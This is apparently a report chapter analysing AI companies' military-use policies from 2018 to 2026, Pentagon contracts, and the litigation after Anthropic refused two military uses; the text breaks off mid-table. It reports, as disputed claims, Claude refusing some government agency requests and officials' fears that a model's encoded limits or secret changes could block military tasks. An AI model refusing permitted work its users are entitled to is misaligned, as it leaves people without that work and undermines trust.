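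Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily. In Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, a spokesperson says the request was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" and that the company offered to meet through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. By December, about 1,200 London employees were preparing to vote. The ballot will be better evidence of staff opinion than the petitions, because everyone in the group can take part, though some may vote for a union because of pay or job security.

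Winning the ballot wouldn't give workers a veto over military contracts. Management says the union could negotiate over holidays and hours but not over which contracts Google accepts, and British law largely supports this position. A union that wins recognition through the statutory process can require an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but bargaining over anything else needs the employer's agreement. The organizers' stronger leverage is that Google can't easily replace them. Their campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini. A strike could do Google more harm than a petition, but only if enough of the researchers it most needs took part.

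A right to refuse would protect someone whom Google assigned to a drone project, but it would do less for most DeepMind staff, who improve models that Google sells to hospitals, advertisers and armies. A researcher who makes Gemini better at reading images may never receive a military assignment, yet the Pentagon can use the improvement.

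## Company rules on military use, 2018 to 2026

Researchers who improve a general-purpose model depend on their employer's rules to keep it out of weapons. But a company's contracts with armed forces are mostly secret and can override its public usage policy. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each dropped a public ban on military uses or made an exception to one. Their stated reasons and the dates help show how much the arms-race framing influenced these changes.

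Published rules are weak evidence of what companies prevent. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that ten leading developers all published their prohibitions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

### From bans to exceptions

In June 2018, a week after telling staff that it would leave Project Maven, Google listed four kinds of AI it would not build. They were technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose" is to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The company said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. These limits were much narrower than the employees' letter had demanded. The words "principal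 purpose" also allowed a general-purpose model that analysts could use to find targets, since injuring people isn't such a model's main purpose.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It then removed the second phrase while rewriting the whole policy page, but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed the change, which the company hadn't announced. A spokesperson told Verdict that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had been unclear whether the old rule allowed this. That is a good reason to permit defensive software, but a narrow exception would have been enough. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new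 wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined.

Anthropic instead kept its ban and added an exception. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June that year, prohibited designing weapons and using Claude for "battlefield management applications", but allowed the company to agree different terms with governments. Later that month Anthropic announced that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, though still not to design or use weapons. Its examples included exposing sabotage campaigns and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act.

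Meta did much the same for its Llama models, which anyone can download. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2023, prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses, but in November 2024 Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. One contractor, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, still bans military uses, though Meta invites government agencies in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* to write in about prohibited uses.

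Around the time of Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese army had turned Llama 2 into a military chatbot. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* summarizes the report and judges the chatbot not especially powerful. Meta's ban on military use had not stopped the researchers, and Meta can't switch off a downloaded copy. A ban on a downloadable model mostly restrains users who obey it, so Meta could argue more plausibly than its competitors that its rule held back only its own side.

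In February 2025, Google dropped its list, including the outright ban on weapons it had adopted in 2018. It kept a commitment to international law and the weighing of benefits against risks that Demis Hassabis cited to reassure employees. Google had promised a similar test in 2018, but in addition to the ban. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that didn't mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025).

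### The reasons companies gave

The table sorts the reasons by kind. It includes two later steps by OpenAI and one by Meta.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason in its own words | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops ban on "military and warfare" | "to be clearer" | None in the published changelog; customer demand, according to its spokesperson |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allows foreign intelligence analysis | "the unique needs of government users" | Customer demand |
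| November 2024 | Clegg for Meta | Opens Llama to US defence users | "the global race for AI leadership" | Rivalry, support for democracies |
| February 2025 | Google | Drops ban on weapons and some surveillance | "democracies should lead in AI development" | Rivalry, support for democracies |
| September 2025 | Kaplan for Meta | Adds five more allied countries, NATO and EU institutions | "maintaining US and allied AI leadership" | Rivalry, support for democracies |
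| February 2026 | OpenAI | Accepts "all lawful purposes" on classified networks | "growing threats from potential adversaries" | Rivalry |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Permits some uses in targeting | "changes in AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment" | Rivalry, support for democracies |

No company gave legal compliance as a reason for any of these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first two without mentioning a rival state. Companies used the arms-race framing in their explanations from November 2024.

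On 24 October 2024, nine months after it dropped its ban on military use, OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should continue to lead in AI, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". President Biden issued his memorandum on AI and national security the same day. Google used nearly the same phrase the following February, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". The similarity suggests that the phrase had become a standard justification, so it is poor evidence of why either company changed its rules. OpenAI may have been thinking about China when it dropped the ban in January 2024, but it didn't need to make that argument publicly to change its rules.

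In *Responsible AI*, its post explaining the revision, Google also gave reasons that had nothing to do with rivals. It wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that the G7 and other bodies had since published their own frameworks. Those are sensible reasons for revising principles written in 2018, but neither they nor the "global competition" Google also cited explains why it had to remove the ban on weapons in particular.

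### What the Pentagon contracts added

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to supply their best language models, join war games with officials, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques", so a supplier would help shape the Pentagon's view of its adversaries. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that AI companies' risk forecasts had so far tended to stress dangers that suited the companies, including "a purported AI arms race". The briefings aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether Google's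 were slanted.

The contracts also show that a public policy may reveal little about military use. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* still limited government exceptions to models at "AI Safety Level 2", the company's category for less dangerous systems. Anthropic had placed its strongest model in a higher category that May, two months before it agreed to supply the Pentagon with its best models. Its published policy has meanwhile become stricter. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* online in November 2026 bans targeting and fire-control software, as well as the arming of drones. Yet American forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran, presumably under separate contract terms, which the public policy still allows.

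#### OpenAI's terms of February 2026

OpenAI finalized its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. The next day it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), making this the best documented of the classified deals. The company named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract itself lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", so how much the red lines add to the law's own limits depends on how each one is worded.

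The limit on weapons adds the least to existing rules. The Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause mostly repeats what officials already had to do. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, and that later changes can't loosen it. If so, the contract would hold the Pentagon to the 2023 directive even after the revision that President Trump has ordered. But in the published extract, the directive's date appears only in a sentence about testing, not in the one on human control.

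OpenAI's technical limits go beyond the law. It provides the model only through the cloud, keeps control of the software that blocks prohibited requests, and involves its own security-cleared staff. A disconnected drone couldn't use a model that runs in a data centre, though a connected one might still take instructions from it. These safeguards may also conflict with Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can block an AI system that American forces depend on.

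The surveillance terms are the clearest case of a contract limit that may go further than the law. After criticism of the first version, OpenAI announced on 2 March that the Pentagon had agreed not to track Americans deliberately, even with personal data bought from commercial sources. American agencies have bought such data without warrants, so the government might otherwise have considered this tracking lawful. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for dispute. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract.

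Papers from the same lawsuit suggest that the Pentagon had wanted fewer safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document that described models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom decline a user's request. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final contract, then withdrew that statement. The Pentagon says no active OpenAI contract contains those words. The documents are good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but they don't establish that OpenAI agreed. Officials blacked out the matching passage in the February contract, along with a whole section called "System Oversight".

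In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for national security work that were looser on weapons than its red line. OpenAI wrote that appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Under the principles, people must decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where and for how long. OpenAI scrutinises work on targeting more closely but doesn't rule it out. A weapon that picks its own targets within such limits is still an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because nobody decides on each attack. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, incorporate these principles. They keep a general ban on developing or using weapons but allow OpenAI to grant exceptions to approved partners. A printed copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that the company had required its own approval for national security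 uses since at least October 2025.

### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had taken over xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models. Officials added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for systems that hold secret and more sensitive information. Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches deals with eight AI companies for military development* reports that the products would also go onto GenAI.mil, a platform open to the department's several million personnel.

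Little is public about the terms. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the seven original agreements as being for "lawful operational use", and Oracle's announcement (2026) uses the phrase "lawful use". Officials did not disclose the contracts' value, when deployment would start or which models would come first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

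The phrase "lawful use" restates an obligation the Pentagon already has. It might let a supplier claim breach of contract if the military broke the law, but not over a classified operation the supplier never hears of. The law sets few specific limits on military AI, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that week that Congress was far from adding more. Some of the eight may have negotiated further limits in private, as OpenAI did in February.

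Google's terms appear weaker than OpenAI's. Google signed on 27 April, while its researchers were protesting, and described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post cites a report that the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", though Reuters could not verify this. A Pentagon official did confirm the "lawful use" wording to the Washington Examiner, in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. If the report is right, Google cannot enforce what its agreement states about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

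The eight signatures support the replaceability argument less than they seem to. Oracle and Amazon mainly rent out computing capacity and Nvidia mainly sells chips, so they may have given up little by agreeing to lawful use. OpenAI is a closer test because it also develops advanced models, and it agreed almost at once to replace Anthropic on classified networks. But OpenAI then obtained a limit on surveillance that went beyond "lawful use", so the Pentagon didn't get exactly the terms it had demanded from Anthropic.

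### When companies imposed limits

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a service from a military customer. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military.

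Several conditions made this possible. Microsoft already had a rule that covered the case. Journalists supplied evidence of a specific breach, which Microsoft could check against its own business records without reading the customer's data. The services ran on Microsoft's machines, so it could switch them off. Employees had protested for months. The customer was a foreign military unit, which couldn't bar Microsoft from American government work.

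Few of these conditions hold for the Pentagon's classified networks. Reporters and employees can seldom see what happens on them, and a "lawful use" contract may leave no company rule to break. The American government can also punish a supplier in ways that Israel can't. Seven months after restricting Unit 8200, Microsoft accepted "lawful operational use" in the United States. The restriction may not have ended the surveillance, since the *Guardian* reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

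OpenAI added surveillance terms for different reasons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the change followed a widespread backlash and that the deal had looked shaky without the new terms. Sam Altman approached Emil Michael at the Pentagon to renegotiate the wording. The Pentagon had just lost one supplier of advanced models for classified work and had reason to avoid losing another, so OpenAI had more bargaining power than it would have had in May. The public pressure also concerned the surveillance of Americans, who can complain to Congress or stop paying for ChatGPT. People abroad who might be harmed by an autonomous weapon have no such influence, which may partly explain why OpenAI tightened its rules on surveillance and later loosened those on targeting.

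### Testing the explanations by date

The dates can't show that an earlier event caused a rule change, but they can rule out a later event unless the company expected it. Companies may also decide on changes months before publishing them, and they watch one another, so these four changes aren't independent tests.

| Possible cause | Date | First loosened its rules before | First loosened its rules after |
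|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | February 2022 | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google |
| Trump's return to office | January 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Google |
| Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million | July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google | None |

The war in Ukraine began early enough to have influenced all four companies, but none changed its rules soon after the invasion. OpenAI kept its ban for almost two more years. Meta released Llama 2 with a ban on military uses about 17 months into the war. None of the four mentioned Ukraine when it announced its change. The dates alone can't rule out that the war made military work more respectable over time.

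Trump's return can't explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta loosened their rules while Biden was president, unless they were anticipating it. Meta might have been, since it made its announcement the day before the election, but nothing in Clegg's post suggests this. Google's motive is harder to judge. It dropped its pledge about two weeks after the inauguration, which its chief executive attended, and about a week after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, alarmed American investors. The timing fits either a wish for the new administration's favour or worry about Chinese competition.

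The change of government explains the later step much better. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta allowed some military uses on terms they had chosen themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Google accepted lawful use as the starting point, after the January memorandum ordered officials to put that language into every AI contract. The evidence for this link is more than timing, because the memorandum required the same clause that the companies later accepted. The memorandum also described military AI as a race, so the effects of the change of government and the race framing can't be fully separated here.

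The large contracts came too late to have caused the first changes directly, though companies may loosen their rules to win contracts. OpenAI was already working with DARPA before it changed its policy. But the Pentagon's interest was still tentative. Two months before the change, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, had said that most commercial systems of this kind weren't mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. The $200 million figures are ceilings, so they don't show how much each company earned or expected to earn.

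Talk of a race with China was already common in Washington when Google wrote its ban in 2018, so this framing alone was not enough to prevent a refusal. By 2024, however, companies had language models that armies might want for many kinds of work. This change fits the dates for all four companies, and the reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave before the industry began to cite the need for democracies to lead as the reason for its military work.

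## Case study: Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

Anthropic loosened its rules on military use in 2024, as its competitors did, but in 2026 it refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause and lost its defence work. The lawsuits that followed made private emails, internal memoranda and sworn statements public, so this refusal is much better documented than the others. The fullest account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts and ruled mostly for Anthropic. A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result a month later.

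### From supplier to supply-chain risk

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. By January 2026, defence users could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, on looser terms than ordinary customers. Anthropic prohibited two uses throughout, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's records show no concern before March 2026 that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

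In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December until early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Lin describes the exchange as respectful.

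In January, Pete Hegseth ordered that the clause be included in every AI contract, and Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Newspapers cited unnamed sources in reports on the talks, and each side complained to the other about the coverage.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not dispute. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to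 supply Claude without the two limits.

These threats are hard to reconcile. An official who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would hardly want to force it to keep supplying them, though a government does have good reason to worry about a supplier that is both essential and unreliable. The threats make more sense as two ways to pressure the company than as two assessments of the same risk. The government carried out only the designation, so neither court had to decide whether the government could use the Act to make an AI company give up a limit on use.

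Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence.

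The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. It was the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

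### The Pentagon's argument

The government argues first that elected officials direct the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Anthropic had not asked to approve military plans, but a ban on a type of use can work like a veto if nobody is sure what it covers. Michael said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, the company's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If that is accurate, an officer dealing with an incoming attack might have had to wait for the company's answer.

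Officials also cited two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Later, an Anthropic executive commented to a company that supplied software for a military operation, questioning the use of Claude in the operation. Even a question like that might suggest to a commander that Anthropic could object next time.

The technical part of the argument concerns how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Officials can test how the model responds to sample requests, but they can't determine its future behaviour by reading its code. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In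 California, the government argued that Anthropic might quietly alter a future model before delivery to reflect its own moral judgements. Tests could miss a change that affected the model's behaviour only in rare situations.

A designation also has a wider effect than cancelling a contract. Other defence contractors build Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on its model. Officials said they needed the designation to deal with this risk.

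Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, wrote the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system that military missions depend on. This is the best version of the government's case because it doesn't treat dissent as disloyalty. By this argument, the designation is justified only if the government was responding to that dependence and not to criticism.

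### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On autonomous warfare, it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. Amodei wrote to Michael that the company's proposals came from knowing "how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency could therefore intrude on people's privacy in new ways without breaking the law. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Greater accuracy would address that risk but not the gap in the law, which a more capable model could make worse.

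Anthropic also claimed the right any business has to turn down work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He wrote in his public statement that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Before the designation, he told officials that the company did not object to the use its executive had questioned.

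Anthropic's strongest reply to the charge of a veto was that, once the Pentagon has a model, the company can't see what officials ask it, alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each request, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. *Fortune* had reported that Anthropic built the two limits into Claude as safeguards, but the California record describes them as purely contractual for defence users.

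The government offered no evidence against this account. It first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and later stressed that Anthropic might secretly change the model before delivery. Law & Crime quotes a brief in which Anthropic called the original claim "a demonstrably false premise" and said Hegseth had abandoned it. In California, government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

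Even a purely contractual limit has some effect, because officials who keep their agreements would not use Claude for a prohibited task, even if the software would perform it. The Pentagon would therefore lose a capability it wanted. That loss is a good reason to choose another supplier for the task, but a much weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

### Two statutes and two courts

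Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress requires challenges under one, section 4713, to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The California court heard the challenge under the other, section 3252, along with the claims about Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
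| Origin | A defence law that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
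| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In her first ruling, on 26 March, Lin blocked the measures before her until she could decide the case. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* quotes her description of them as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech. She pointed out that under Hegseth's ban, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not be a defence contractor. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

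On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, after weighing the harm each side might suffer in the meantime. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the three judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". The law firm Jones Walker notes that the panel called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. MeriTalk reported that, for the time being, the company was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies.

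On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and found that openly insisting on a contract term was not one. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

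Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the other designation four weeks later. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a national security risk. He gave three reasons: Anthropic encodes restrictions into its models, those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would do what they needed.

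#### Why the rulings differed

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. A domestic company that states its terms openly is hard to describe as an "adversary" intent on subversion, but "any person" who might "manipulate" a product is a much wider category. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress had other threats in mind. Both laws refer to sabotage and malicious functions, so the 2018 wording doesn't obviously cover a contract dispute.

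The courts also reviewed measures of different severity. Lin considered a ban across the federal government and a boycott by private companies, while the appeals court considered only whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain. That exclusion is easier to connect to a military risk.

The judges also drew different conclusions from much the same facts. Lin gave little weight to the refusals at the public health agency, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She found no reason to believe that the company would secretly tamper with a model. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough that officials could not be sure how Claude would perform. That standard is easier to meet, and it could apply to many suppliers because every advanced model is somewhat unpredictable.

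Lin and the majority also disagreed about procedure. Lin found that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer the charges before the government acted, because it could have corrected Michael's mistake about how Claude works. The majority held that prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the notice on 4 March but the determination only on 19 March. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent, although Michael had written on the day the notice arrived that a deal was close.

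Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had joined the April order, but at the May hearing she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued in dissent that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is probably a mistake for "did not", since the argument as printed would support the majority.

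On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its September ruling, either through the same panel or with all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. By 20 November the court had not decided, and the ruling remained in force. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small number to base a forecast on.

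### Punishment for refusing or for speaking out?

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed most directly about motive. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term. Lin held that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the penalties, and that the government had not shown it would have imposed them without that criticism.

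The best evidence for Lin's view comes from the officials' own statements. In his memorandum, Michael described how Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" negotiating problem to an unacceptable threat. He cited its contract terms, but also its use of the talks for "public relations" and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's announcement opened by accusing the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". The two limits had been in place for two years without any penalty, and the threat of designation came only after the dispute was public.

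There is also considerable evidence for the majority's view. Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting and tied it to one condition, that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. Amodei had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing defence work. Lin answers that accepting the clause would not have saved Anthropic, because government lawyers later wrote that officials feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the contract. But the lawyers wrote this months later, to defend a decision already made, so what Hegseth said at the meeting is better evidence of what he would have done.

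Both accounts can be partly right. If Anthropic had accepted the clause, it probably would not have been designated. Its public criticism may explain why the penalties went so far, since the Pentagon could have ended the contract dispute by buying from another company. Trump's ban also covered agencies with no military role, which looks more like an attempt to make an example of Anthropic than an attempt to protect weapons systems.

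OpenAI is a partial comparison. It announced its own "red lines" a day after Trump's order and was not penalized, so stating limits publicly was not enough to bring a penalty. But OpenAI had also accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause and had not spent weeks criticizing the Pentagon's position. A company that quietly refused the clause would be a better test, though no such case is publicly known.

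Lin's ruling protects a supplier's right to criticize the government, but not a right to keep its contract while refusing the government's terms, since both sides accepted that the Pentagon can choose its vendors. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that refuses can also lose the defence work it does through other contractors. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, companies that refuse military uses may still lose Pentagon contracts.

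### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's largest loss figures are forecasts. It told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin's order blocked most of the measures after about a month, so they never had their full effect.

The losses Anthropic had already suffered were smaller. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, including an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. A partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the federal drug regulator. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin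 gave these little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

Some customers may avoid Anthropic even where the law allows them to use it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome told contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a contractor that earns most of its money from the Pentagon, replacing a chatbot is cheaper than a dispute about which uses the exclusion covers. The damage to Anthropic could therefore be larger than the court papers show, though nobody has published a measure of it.

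#### How replaceable was Claude?

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, which supports the replaceability argument as it applies to the contract. Claude's six-month phase-out and continued use in the war with Iran suggest that the model was harder to replace.

The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. In April the company began offering it to selected partners for defending computer networks. Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials that month, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company was a saboteur. The Pentagon had barred Anthropic from all its systems, not just from weapons, which weakens the possible reply that defending networks is different from depending on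 a model in battle.

#### Who supported Anthropic in court

Outside groups filed 15 briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one for the government. The company's supporters included retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and 149 former judges. *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges urged the court not to defer to the government simply because it invoked national security. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities while their employers were negotiating or signing agreements with the Pentagon.

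No maker of a competing AI model filed under its own name, but four technology trade associations filed jointly. One of them, CCIA, has Google and Amazon as members. The associations said their members feared being treated similarly, without any findings or process. A trade association can say this with less risk than a company bidding for defence work.

The variety of groups that filed briefs is more informative than the number of briefs. Supporters choose whether to file and the government rarely needs outside help, so the number is weak evidence of the strength of the legal case. Groups that seldom agree about weapons or regulation objected to the penalty, and many of them could do so without sharing Anthropic's views on autonomous weapons.

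### Security, personality and party

The race with China played a small part in the case against Anthropic. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China or any other rival in AI when they announced the penalties. They wrote about troops, patriotism and who commands the military. Michael did use a Chinese missile attack as an example in the talks, but in the parts of his memorandum that Lin quotes, the "hostile party" is Anthropic.

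| Reason | Who gave it | Does it depend on an AI race? |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials direct the military | Trump, Hegseth | No |
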